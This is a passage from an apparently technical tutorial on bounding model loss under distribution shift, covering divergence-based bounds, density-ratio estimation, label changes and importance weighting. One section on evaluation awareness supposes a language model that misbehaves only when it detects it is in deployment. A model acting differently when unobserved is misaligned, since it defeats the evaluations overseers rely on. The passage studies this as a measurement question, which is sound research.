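| 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 2 |
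| 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.152 | 2.5 | 51 |

At a source loss of 0.5, the KL limits are about the same as those from Pinsker's inequality. At a source loss of 0.001, the limit on KL(Q‖P) is 30 times as large as at 0.5, and the limit on the chi-squared divergence is 250 times as large. A kind of user can then be up to 51 times as common in deployment as in training.

### Rare failures

A permitted rise of 0.05 is of little use to developers mainly concerned with a failure that should almost never happen. Suppose the application makes a dangerous forecast in 0.1% of cases across all adults, and its developers release it only to the oldest tenth. The rate in that group could be at most 1%, which would happen if all the dangerous forecasts concerned that tenth.

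The maximum-ratio inequality gives exactly this 1%. For the same shift, the chi-squared divergence is 9, so the chi-squared inequality allows 9.6%. KL(Q‖P) is log 10, or 2.30, so the KL inverse allows about 43%. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound above 100%, and Theorem 4.1 gives no bound because KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

The answers differ because each inequality must hold for every target population with the same value of its measure. A release to the oldest tenth has a KL(Q‖P) of 2.30, but so does a population in which the failing cases are 432 times as common and all others are proportionally rarer. The logarithm turns that 432-fold increase into 6.07, and averaging over the target population reduces it further. A chi-squared limit of 9 rules out the second population, whose divergence is about 186, but still allows failures to become 96 times as common. A maximum ratio of 10 allows only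 a tenfold increase.

Making failures rarer in training barely improves the KL guarantee. The table keeps the same shift and changes only the source failure rate.

| Source failure rate | KL inverse | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

Between the last two rows the source failure rate falls by a factor of 1,000. The maximum-ratio bound falls by the same factor and the chi-squared bound by about 32, but the KL bound only halves. The definition of kl(q‖p) explains this, since it implies

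q ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log 2) / log(1/p).

The bound depends on the source failure rate only through its logarithm. To guarantee a target rate of 1% from this KL divergence alone, the source rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰². An average log ratio such as the KL divergence is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee about rare events.

A test calculation supports the maximum-ratio figure. If the developers test one case from each of 3,000 adults and find no dangerous forecasts, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such forecasts is at most about 0.1%. About 300 of those adults belong to the oldest tenth. From their cases alone, the developers can be 95% confident only that the rate in that group is at most about 1%. With a tenfold ratio, only a tenth of the tests are relevant, and the maximum-ratio inequality loosens the bound by about the same factor of ten.

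### Rényi divergences

The KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio all belong to one family. For any order a greater than 1, the Rényi divergence of Q from P is

D_a(Q‖P) = log( E_P[(Q/P)^a] ) / (a − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order a becomes KL(Q‖P) as a approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) at a = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the maximum density ratio as a goes to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it never decreases as a rises. A bound on the chi-squared divergence therefore also bounds KL(Q‖P), but KL(Q‖P) can be small even when the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

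Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a transfer inequality for every order above 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, in natural logarithms and with P as the source, it is

q ≤ ( p · exp(D_a(Q‖P)) )^((a−1)/a).

Like the proof of the maximum-ratio inequality, this proof starts by writing q as the average of (Q/P) · ℓ under P. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, bounds this average by the product of a factor for the ratio and a factor for the loss. The first factor is a power of exp(D_a). The second involves the average of a power of ℓ. Because the exponent is above 1 and ℓ never exceeds 1, this average is at most p.

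In the release to the oldest tenth, the Rényi divergence is log 10 at every order. Van Erven and Harremoës derive this for any target that is a restricted part of the source. The bound still depends heavily on the order. With a source failure rate of 0.1%, the bound is 22% at order 1.5, 10% at order 2, 2.5% at order 5 and 1.6% at order 10, and it tends to 1% as the order grows. A given divergence value is more informative at a high order than at a low one, because it excludes more target populations.

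Mansour and colleagues also show that their inequality is nearly the tightest possible if you know the divergence at only one order. They construct a bad target by making the failing tasks more common and all other tasks proportionally rarer. At order 2, with the numbers above, this target has a failure rate of 9.5%, close to the upper bound of 10%.

The maximum ratio can be infinite even for a mild shift, so it is not always the best measure. If the mean of one normally distributed feature rises by half a standard deviation, Q/P grows without limit as the feature increases, but the Rényi divergence of order a is a/8, which is finite at every finite order. Suppose the source failure rate is again 0.1%. The upper bound on the failure rate after the shift is 4.4% from the KL inverse, 1.8% from the chi-squared inequality, and 0.57% from the Rényi inequality at its best order, about 7.4. The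 highest failure rate this shift can actually produce is 0.48%, which occurs when the failures are exactly the tasks with the highest values of the feature.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use Rényi divergences to bound how far a rare event's probability can change when the model behind it is wrong. They describe the usual KL bound as suited to typical quantities, and for rare events they optimise over the order of the Rényi divergence. Their upper bound becomes trivial once KL(Q‖P) exceeds log(1/p), where p is the event's probability under P. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this threshold is 6.9 nats.

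High orders depend on the tasks where Q/P is largest, which are by definition scarce in the source data. A bound that looks best in theory may therefore need a quantity the developers cannot estimate reliably.

### Distances that stay finite when the tasks differ

Total variation distance (TV) gives the bound q ≤ p + TV for any loss between 0 and 1, with no condition on P or Q. For the release with 5% new users, it correctly limits q − p to at most 0.05, while every measure based on Q/P is infinite.

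Total variation distance can be small when other measures are large. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) cites a random walk that needs n log n steps to approach its long-run distribution in total variation, but n² log n steps to approach it in chi-squared divergence.

Total variation is nearly useless for rare failures. The distance between all adults and the oldest tenth is 0.9, so a failure rate of 0.1% among all adults guarantees only that the rate among the oldest tenth is at most 90.1%. Any limit of the form p plus a constant, where p is the source failure rate, cannot fall below that constant, however small p is.

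If the expected loss on every task is known to lie between two numbers, the rise is at most their difference times the total variation distance. In the two-task example the expected losses are 0.01 and 0.21, so the rise is at most 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, which is again the exact rise.

Total variation ignores how similar two tasks are. Suppose tasks differ only in one setting, which is a whole number in training and a whole number plus 0.1 at deployment. No task occurs in both populations, so the total variation distance is 1, even if each deployment task is almost identical to a training task.

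Wasserstein distance takes this similarity into account. It requires a measure of distance between tasks, and equals the smallest average distance that source tasks must be moved to match the target population. In this case it is at most 0.1 if the only change is that each setting increases by 0.1.

To turn this into a guarantee, the developers must assume that similar tasks have similar losses. If the expected loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks, then q ≤ p + L·W, where W is the Wasserstein distance. The proof pairs each source task with the target task it becomes and adds up the changes in loss. With L = 0.2 and W = 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.02.

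That assumption can fail badly. A robot may just fit through a gap but hit the wall if the gap is a millimetre narrower, so its loss jumps from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance. Randomness in the robot's movements may smooth the expected loss, but L could still be very large. Total variation needs no such assumption because it is the case in which any two different tasks are one unit apart, so every loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with L = 1.

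The table lists what each measure requires and what it gives in three of the examples. The "oldest tenth" and "half-deviation shift" examples both start from a source failure rate of 0.1%. The loss lies between 0 and 1 except where noted in the table.

| Measure | What it needs | Limit on target loss q | Two tasks (true value 11%) | Oldest tenth (at most 1%) | Half-deviation shift (at most 0.48%) |
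|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, by Pinsker | KL finite in at least one direction | p + √(KL/2) | 36% | none | 25% |
| KL, by inverse | Target tasks all possible in source; KL(Q‖P) finite | largest q with kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(Q‖P) | 25% | 43% | 4.4% |
| Chi-squared | χ²(Q‖P) finite | p + √(χ² · p(1−p)) | 21%, or 11% with the actual variance | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| Rényi, best order | D_a(Q‖P) finite at some order above 1 | (p · exp(D_a))^((a−1)/a) | 12.5% | 1% | 0.57% |
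| Maximum ratio | Q/P bounded; any non-negative loss | p · max(Q/P) | 12.5% | 1% | none |
| Total variation | No condition on P or Q | p + TV | 35%, or 11% with the range of the loss | 90% | 20% |
| Wasserstein | A distance between tasks; loss changes by at most L per unit | p + L·W | 11% with L = 0.2 | depends on L | depends on L |

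## Estimating the ratio and finding changes it misses

The limits in the last section all assume that the size of the shift is known, but in practice nobody knows P or Q. The developers of the health application have data sets from the source users they trained on and from some target users after a pilot release. They must estimate the ratio from these data sets, and some estimation errors make a guarantee look stronger than it is.

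### From data sets to a density ratio

The usual procedure first describes each user with a short list of numbers z, such as age, average blood sugar and day-to-day variation. Each user then counts as one data point, regardless of how many readings they supplied. The developers should compute z from the same number of readings for everyone, because an average of 10 readings fluctuates more than an average of 500. If pilot users have fewer readings, a classifier could separate the two groups by the amount of data alone.

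Next, the developers pool the users, label each one as source or target, and train a classifier to estimate c(z), the probability that a user with description z comes from the target population. If the pool contains n_P source users and n_Q target users, Bayes' rule gives

c(z) / (1 − c(z)) = n_Q · Q(z) / (n_P · P(z)).

The left-hand side is the odds that the user is a target user. Rearranging gives the density ratio:

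Q(z)/P(z) = (n_P/n_Q) · c(z) / (1 − c(z)).

*Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning (Feng and Tian, 2024) presents this formula. In the two-task example, suppose the pool has 1,000 source users and 250 target users, so n_P/n_Q is 4. Kind A accounts for 800 source users and 125 target users, so the odds are 125/800 and the ratio is four times that, or 0.625. For kind B, the odds are 125/200 and the ratio is 2.5. Both ratios are exact. Without the factor n_P/n_Q, they would be four times too small.

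The formula gives a ratio between descriptions, while Theorem 4.1 of Jose and colleagues uses a ratio between tasks. As with the data sets in the coin experiment, the KL divergence between descriptions is at most the KL divergence between tasks, and may be much smaller. Developers who put the ratio between descriptions into Theorem 4.1 will therefore underestimate the shift term on average.

The estimate is also least reliable where the ratio is largest. With equal numbers of source and target users, a classifier probability of 0.98 means a ratio of 49, and 0.99 means a ratio of 99. Few classifiers are accurate enough to tell these apart. Feng and Tian warn of overfitting and suggest training the classifier on a separate sample.

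### Kernel density and least-squares estimators

Another approach is to estimate P(z) and Q(z) separately, then compute Q(z)/P(z). A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each observed user and averages the bumps. Feng and Tian point out that dividing by a small estimated density magnifies any error in the numerator. Estimating both densities is also harder than necessary. If the populations differ only in age, and age is independent of the other features, Q/P depends on age alone, but the kernel method still estimates two densities over every feature in z.

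Least-squares estimators fit a function w(z) directly to the ratio. They aim to minimise the average of (w − Q/P)² over source users, which seems to require the unknown ratio. Expanding the square avoids this. The average of w · Q/P under P equals the average of w under Q, and the term containing (Q/P)² does not depend on w. It is therefore enough to minimise

½ E_P[w(z)²] − E_Q[w(z)],

and the two samples provide estimates of both averages. If w takes the value a for kind A and b for kind B, the expression is ½(0.8a² + 0.2b²) − 0.5a − 0.5b, which is smallest at a = 0.625 and b = 2.5. For more complicated descriptions, w is usually a weighted sum of fixed functions of z. One popular version, uLSIF, has an explicit formula for the best weights, although the fitted ratio can come out negative and then needs correcting to zero.

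Different estimators can give very different ratios for the same data. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, compared several on six real source–target pairs. Five pairs used US census records, with one state as the source and another as the target. The sixth used a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing data, with earlier months as the source and later months as the target. uLSIF and a related kernel method, KLIEP, returned nearly constant ratios, with an effective sample size about 97% of the actual one. For a classifier's ratios, the share was 9% to 28%. For an exact ratio, this share equals 1/(1 + χ²), so the kernel results correspond to a chi-squared divergence of about 0.03 and the classifier's results to one between 2.6 and 10. The true ratios for these data are unknown. Enabe and Provasi ran the kernel methods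 at default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

### What a classifier can prove about the shift

A classifier can also measure the shift without any conversion to a ratio. Suppose it flags 80% of target users as target users (its hit rate) and 20% of source users (its false-alarm rate). The event "the classifier flags this user" then has probability 0.8 under Q and 0.2 under P, so the total variation distance is at least 0.6. Reducing each user to flagged or not flagged cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence in either direction is at least

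0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) = 0.83.

By the same argument, χ²(Q‖P) is at least 2.25 and the maximum of Q/P is at least 4. The floor in Theorem 4.1 is at least √(0.83/2), or about 0.64, so the theorem can give only a very weak guarantee.

The developers must measure these rates on users the classifier did not train on, and small samples weaken the conclusion. If they observe these rates on 100 held-out users from each population, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence only that the hit rate is at least 66% and the false-alarm rate is at most 34%. The total variation distance is then at least 0.33 and the KL divergence at least 0.22. With 1,000 users from each population, these lower bounds rise to 0.51 and 0.58.

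Even if one classifier does no better than chance at telling source users from target users, a better classifier may still separate them. Suppose target users have the same average blood sugar as source users but much larger swings. A classifier given only the averages will fail, while one given the swings may separate the groups almost perfectly.

Even the best possible classifier can score close to chance when the shift is serious. In the earlier example, 5% of new users had a new form of diabetes, and every measure based on Q/P is infinite. The best classifier flags exactly those users, so it has a hit rate of 5% and no false alarms. On equal numbers of source and target users, it is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

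Direct estimates of KL divergence have the same one-sided character. Feng and Tian present a formula by Nguyen and colleagues, in which KL(Q‖P) is the largest value of

E_Q[log h(z)] − E_P[h(z)] + 1

over all positive functions h. The maximum occurs at h = Q/P, and any other function gives a smaller value. In the two-task example, the exact ratios of 0.625 and 2.5 give 0.223, while flatter estimates of 0.8 and 1.5 give only 0.151. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the divergence, but a poor estimate of the ratio gives a figure that is too low. To get an upper limit, the developers must assume something about the ratio, such as how smooth it is.

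### How accurate the estimates are

Feng and Tian quote Kpotufe's convergence rate for a simple estimator, which divides the share of target users within some distance of z by the share of source users within the same distance. If the source descriptions fill a bounded region, the ratio is bounded, and it changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, then the average error is at most of order (log n / n)^(1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features and n is the number of users in the smaller sample. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes 8 times as many users with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten, which is a serious obstacle when each data point is a whole task.

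A bounded ratio is itself a strong assumption, and the half-deviation shift in the last section already violates it. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid the assumption by first estimating the relative density ratio

φ(z) = Q(z) / ((1−α)P(z) + αQ(z)),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This ratio never exceeds 1/α. They estimate φ with a kernel method, cap the estimate, and convert it back with Q/P = (1−α)φ / (1−αφ). The cap keeps the final ratio below a threshold that grows with the sample.

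Their first theorem shows that, with n points from each population, the error in φ is at most of order n^(−s/(2s+1)), where s ≥ ½ measures how smooth φ is relative to the kernel. This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning no method can guarantee a faster one for every ratio of that smoothness.

Converting back to Q/P loses accuracy. For α = ½, φ is twice the probability that a perfect classifier would report on equal samples, so the problem of telling 0.98 from 0.99 returns. The second theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that the average of (Q/P)^k over source points is finite for some k above 2, which is the same as a finite Rényi divergence of order k. The error in Q/P is then at most of order n^(−e), where

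e = (1 − 4/k) · s/(2s+1).

This bound shrinks with more data only if k is above 4. At k = 8, its exponent is half the exponent for φ, so with s = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of 8 times.

A larger k improves the rate but can greatly increase the constant that multiplies it. For the half-deviation shift, any k is allowed, but the constant is about 33 at k = 8 and above 10¹⁰ at k = 20. The theorem also requires a bounded range of inputs, so a normally distributed feature would have to be cut off far from its mean. The work is purely theoretical, so it does not show how the method performs on real samples.

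### Carrying the ratio's error into the guarantee

An error in the ratio also affects anything calculated from it. Yan and Chen (2024), in *Transfer Learning for General Estimating Equations with Diverging Number of Covariates*, note that this error can have a first-order effect on estimates that use the ratio as weights. They correct for this by adding a model of how outcomes depend on inputs. The corrected estimate converges to the right answer if either the estimated ratio or the outcome model converges to the true one.

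Enabe and Provasi instead put the error into a PAC-Bayesian bound. Let ŵ be the estimated ratio Q/P, and let r_ŵ(π) be the average source loss after multiplying each observation's loss by ŵ. With probability at least 1−δ, every posterior π satisfies

R_Q(π) ≤ r_ŵ(π) + B + √( [KL(π‖π0) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2] / (2n−1) ).

B is the bias caused by errors in ŵ. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is at most the average of |Q/P − ŵ| over source observations. The rest is a version of McAllester's bound applied to the weighted loss. Their result concerns individual inputs, but the same argument works with tasks as the observations.

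The theorem requires ŵ to be estimated from separate data and the weighted loss to stay between 0 and 1. If weights reach 5, the developers must divide the weighted loss by 5 and multiply the resulting margin by 5. With 1,000 users, KL(π‖π0) = 5 and δ = 0.05, this rescaling increases the margin from 0.09 to 0.46.

Nobody can calculate B outside simulations, because it depends on the true ratio. Including more users in the weighted average does not reduce it. Enabe and Provasi measured the ratio's error in a simulation with a standard normal source, a target whose mean is half a standard deviation higher, and 10,000 samples from each. A neural network trained by least squares had a root-mean-square error of 0.127. It had already passed some natural checks, since its average was close to 1 and its weighted mean and mean square matched the target's within sampling error. Forcing the average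 to 1 during training reduced the error to 0.094. Forcing the weighted mean and mean square to match as well reduced it to 0.080, still above their preset goal of 0.05.

An error of 0.080 could still support a useful guarantee, because it limits B to 0.08 for any loss between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality, which does not account for which tasks became more common, allows a rise of 0.25 for the same shift.

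For larger shifts of 1.5 and 2 standard deviations, the network underestimated the largest ratios. The average of its squared ratio, which should equal 1 + χ²(Q‖P), was between 26% and 87% too low. Developers who used this average in the chi-squared inequality would set too low a limit on the target loss, at shifts large enough for the error to matter.

### When the labelling rule changes

A ratio of input densities misses any change in the outcomes that the same inputs lead to. Jose and colleagues assume that each task has the same data distribution in the source and target populations, which rules out such changes.

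Suppose the application predicts whether a user's blood sugar will be too high in an hour. In an extreme case, the inputs have the same distribution at deployment as in training, but every correct answer is reversed. The input ratio is then 1 everywhere, every divergence between the input distributions is zero, and no classifier that receives only inputs can beat chance at distinguishing training data from deployment data. Applied to the input ratio, all the inequalities in the last section imply that the loss will not rise. But the reversal swaps correct and wrong predictions, so the target error is one minus the source error, and an error rate of 1% becomes 99%.

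The ratio for inputs x and labels y together has two factors:

Q(x,y)/P(x,y) = Q(x)/P(x) · Q(y|x)/P(y|x).

An estimate from inputs alone covers only the first factor, the ratio of input densities. It misses changes in the second, the ratio of label probabilities given the input. Suppose a certain input leads to high blood sugar with probability 0.9 in the source population and 0.1 in the target population. The second factor is then 1/9 for "high" and 9 for "not high", even if the first factor is 1. The KL divergence between the two label distributions for that input is 1.76 nats.

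If the labelling rule counts as part of the task, the reversal replaces every source task with a different target task, so no task belongs to both populations. Q/P is then infinite for every target task, KL divergence is infinite in both directions, and Theorem 4.1 gives no bound. The theorem is still correct, and the misleading result came from describing tasks by their inputs alone and assuming that the rest stayed the same. A fuller description makes this assumption safer, but it can make the ratio much larger and harder to estimate.

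A change that affects only some users is more realistic. For example, 5% of new users might take a drug that reverses the usual pattern after a meal. If the error rate is 99% for them and 1% for everyone else, the overall rate is 5.9%. KL(P‖Q) is 0.051, the same as for the new form of diabetes, if the task includes the drug's effect, but it may be zero if the task includes only the inputs.

Enabe and Provasi found failures on real data that may have this cause. They tested their bound without the unknown term B, at a nominal confidence of 95%, in ten runs on each of the six source–target pairs. The bound held in every run on the three pairs where the share of positive labels hardly changed. On the other three pairs, the bound held in 40% of runs where the share moved by 6 percentage points, in 30% where the share moved by 14 points, and in none on the bank data, where the share rose from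 8.7% to 50.6%.

They conclude that the certificate fails when the relation between inputs and labels changes. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. The share of positive labels can change even when the relation is fixed, if inputs that usually have positive labels become more common. It can also stay the same when the relation reverses, if half the labels are positive. Errors in the estimated ratio could also explain some of the failures, since the tested bound left out B and capped the weights at 5.

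### Impossibility theorems and the joint error

More unlabelled data cannot solve this problem. Two target populations can have identical inputs but opposite labels. A learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data receives the same information in both cases, so it must choose its predictor in the same way. A predictor with error e on one population has error 1−e on the other, so its error is at least one half on one of them. Feng and Tian also call the general problem impossible without further conditions, because the target's labelling rule could be anything.

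They also describe an exception, due to Blanchard and colleagues, that suits learning from many tasks. If the labelling rule differs between tasks but is always the same function of the task's input distribution, a learner can estimate this function from the source tasks and then use a new task's unlabelled inputs to work out that task's rule. This fails if two tasks with the same input distribution have different rules, as in the reversal.

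Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, give a bound that makes the assumption about labels explicit. For a predictor from a chosen class with source error p and target error q,

q ≤ p + d + λ.

The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It can be estimated from unlabelled data. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the class achieves. When the labels reverse, d is 0, but every predictor's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is valid but useless. Calculating λ requires labels from the target.

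*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that d and λ both need to be small even when the labelling rule is shared. The results apply to any learner that has no target labels.

A small d does not guarantee low error on the target. Suppose the source inputs are the even multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are the odd multiples. The same rule labels both populations, giving even multiples 0 and odd multiples 1. The class contains only threshold predictors, which answer 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. Two of these disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal shares of the source and target inputs, so d is at most 0.002. Yet the predictor that always answers 0 is right on every source input and wrong on every target input, and λ is 0.998. A classifier limited to thresholds would also fail to detect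 the shift, although the two populations have no inputs in common.

A small λ is not enough either. Suppose all source users are under 60, all target users are over 60, and two predictors agree on everyone under 60 but disagree on everyone over 60. If one of them is right for both groups, λ is zero, but we cannot tell from the source data which one it is.

### Checking with labelled target tasks

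These theorems do not rule out the simple remedy of obtaining some target labels. The health application gets them without extra work, because the next reading, an hour after each prediction, shows whether the prediction was right.

A complete reversal is easy to detect. Suppose the developers check one prediction from each of five new users and all five are wrong. If the target loss were within the earlier certificate of 0.163, this would happen with probability at most 0.163⁵, or about 1 in 8,700.

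Detecting a smaller change takes many more users. If the drug affects 5% of new users, the developers need 59 users for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. One wrong prediction among 59 would prove little, since a 1% error rate produces at least one about 45% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the developers need about 600 users to be 95% confident that the target error is at most 5 percentage points above the error they measure. Those users would provide a guarantee for the target population without any source data. A few labelled tasks can therefore expose a drastic change, but they cannot certify that no harmful change has occurred. Collecting a hundred predictions from one user cannot replace sampling more users, because the rule may differ between users.

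### Evaluation tasks and deployment tasks

The classifier test also applies to language models, which developers evaluate on one set of tasks and deploy on another. Each prompt or transcript counts as a task, the evaluation tasks are the source, and real use is the target. The model itself can serve as the classifier.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability by prompting models to say whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, which tested nine frontier models. The highest area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random deployment transcript a higher deployment score than a random evaluation transcript, and random guessing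 would give 0.5.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for the same distinction in models' activations. Its calibration data include 200 evaluation prompts and 200 deployment prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In every model tested, a linear classifier on the best layer's activations had an AUROC above 0.7.

An AUROC of A implies a minimum shift. If the hit rate never exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than t at any threshold, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1−t)²/2. The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − √(2(1−A)), and Pinsker's inequality then gives a lower bound on the KL divergence in both directions.

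| Classifier | AUROC | Total variation at least | KL at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model, agentic transcripts | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Best frontier model, all transcripts | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Linear classifier on activations, any tested model | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Even the smallest of these divergences is 20 times the 0.005 limit that Theorem 4.1 requires to keep a rise in loss within 0.05. For the agentic transcripts, a guarantee based only on total variation cannot rule out a failure rate 68 percentage points higher in deployment than in evaluation. A model would show such a rise if it misbehaved exactly when its own deployment score crossed the best threshold. The AUROC does not show that any model does this, because the difference it measures may not affect the model's behaviour.

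The figures describe particular collections of transcripts, and another developer's evaluations may resemble real use more or less closely. Reporting only the best of nine models, or the best layer of a network, also tends to overstate performance on a finite sample. *EvalDetectBench* identifies and corrects for what it calls a generator-identity confound. If different models wrote the evaluation and deployment transcripts, a classifier could score well by recognising the writer. Prompting can instead understate the difference between the two kinds of task, because a model may fail to report a distinction that its activations contain. A score near 0.5 from prompting would therefore not show that the tasks are alike.

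## Reweighting source tasks and adding target tasks

Developers who detect a shift can reweight the source tasks to resemble the target population, or collect target tasks and train on both. Reweighting requires no target labels, but it needs a good estimate of the density ratio and enough source tasks of the kinds that are more common at deployment. Developers can measure deployment performance directly on labelled target tasks, but they usually have few of them.

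### Importance weighting

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source task T by w(T) = Q(T)/P(T). By the same change of measure that introduced the shift term,

E_P[w(T) · ℓ(T)] = E_Q[ℓ(T)],

where ℓ(T) is the expected loss on task T. The weighted source loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss. In the two-task example, with weights of 0.625 and 2.5, its expected value is

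0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 21% = 11%.

This is the exact target error, which Theorem 4.1 could only limit to 36%.

One weight applies to a whole task, including all of a user's readings, and the developers should again measure each loss on held-back readings.

Weights also change the result of training. Suppose the best setting u is 0 for kind A and 1 for kind B, and the loss is the squared distance from it. Without weights, the training loss is lowest at u = 0.2, where the target loss is 0.34. With weights, it is lowest at u = 0.5, where the target loss is 0.25, the smallest possible.

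The identity fails for tasks that P excludes. In the example of the new form of diabetes, every source user has weight 0.95, and the weighted loss leaves out the affected users. One symptom is that the weights average 0.95 instead of 1, but developers who rescale their weights to average 1 will not see it.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted tasks account for much of it. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses the loss of precision as a number of unweighted tasks:

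ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 80 users of kind A and 20 of kind B, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 156.25, so the effective sample size (ESS) of the 100 tasks is 100²/156.25 = 64. In large samples the ESS is close to n/(1 + χ²(Q‖P)), because w has mean 1 under P and w² has mean 1 + χ²(Q‖P).

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews a bound that connects this quantity to the accuracy of the self-normalised estimate, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For any function between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound rescales to (1 + χ²)/n, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 1/√ESS. With 1,000 users in the two-task example, the ESS is 640 and the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.04.

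Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula because it depends only on the weights and ignores the function being averaged. In the two-task example, it gives an effective sample size of 64 for every 100 source users, whichever kind is harder. Suppose the developers score one prediction per user as right or wrong. In large samples, every 100 weighted source users then give an estimate as precise as 43 target users would, because most of the errors fall on the heavily weighted kind. If kind A were the hard one instead, the estimate would be as precise as one from 123 target users.

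Elvira and colleagues also point out that the formula never gives a value below 1, so it cannot show when an estimate has infinite variance. The formula also does not detect missing tasks. In the diabetes example, all the weights are equal, so the ESS equals n even though the estimate omits 5% of the target population.

### How many source tasks weighting needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that in fairly general conditions about exp(KL(Q‖P)) samples are necessary and sufficient. That is about 150 tasks at a divergence of 5 nats and 22,000 at 10. Their theorem for n = exp(KL(Q‖P) + t) limits the average error, for a loss between 0 and 1, to

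e^(−t/4) + 2√(Pr[log w > KL(Q‖P) + t/2]),

where the probability is over target tasks. For n = exp(KL(Q‖P) − t), a matching result shows that even the average weight, which should be 1, is likely to fall well short.

The law holds only if log w stays close to its mean over target tasks, since otherwise the probability in the formula does not become small. The law gives the sample size needed for the worst function, which here is the constant 1, so a particular loss may need fewer samples. The law also holds only on a logarithmic scale. For example, reducing e^(−t/4) to 0.1 takes t = 9.2, which multiplies n by about 10,000, though Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants.

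A sample of 150 tasks may be too small when the divergence is 5 nats. For a normally distributed feature, the divergence reaches 5 nats if the mean moves by 3.16 standard deviations. Half of the target users then lie more than 3.16 standard deviations above the source mean, but only 0.08% of source users do. About nine in ten samples of 150 source users contain nobody in that range, so reweighting them cannot represent that half of the target users.

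*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate law with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. Weighting becomes accurate if and only if w(T)/n tends to zero for a task T drawn at random from the target. (The paper covers estimating the probability of a rare event, and this is the special case of an event that always occurs.) The condition doesn't give the error for a single problem, but it suggests comparing n with the weights of target tasks. In the normal example, 5% of target users have weights above 27,000, so n should be well above that.

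The chi-squared divergence gives a similar figure for this shift, since 1 + χ² is 22,000. For a normal shift with a KL divergence of 10 nats, 1 + χ² is about 490 million. It is never smaller than exp(KL(Q‖P)), because of the ordering of the Rényi divergences. The two criteria may still agree on how the sample size must grow. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) found such agreement in *Beyond exponential tilting* for simulations of rare events under decreasing noise.

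To count the tasks needed to estimate a rare failure rate to within a small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace Q with the target population restricted to failing tasks. For a failure rate of 0.1% and no shift, that divergence is log 1,000, and the law gives 1,000 tasks.

These sample sizes are harder to reach with tasks than with data points. If 1,000 users supply 500 readings each, the developers have 500,000 readings to correct a shift in readings, but only 1,000 users to correct a shift in users. Since log 1,000 is 6.9, a divergence above 6.9 nats requires more users than they have.

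### Making the weights less extreme

Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 moves the weights towards 1 and can reduce the number of tasks needed. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes how a smaller exponent lowers the variance but corrects less of the shift. With an exponent of ½ in the two-task example, 100 tasks count as 90 instead of 64, but the self-normalised estimate of the target error is 7.7% instead of 11%.

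Developers can also raise the effective sample size by leaving features that do not affect the loss out of the weights. In the earlier example, 400 independent features each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, and weights based on all of them make 1,000 users count as 18. If only four of the features affect the loss, weights based on those four make the same users count as 961. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a related result for prediction. If a lower-dimensional summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome, weighting on the summary can give a lower target loss in large samples than weighting on the raw inputs. Dropping a feature that does affect the loss brings back the bias that the weights are meant to remove.

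### An experiment with task weights

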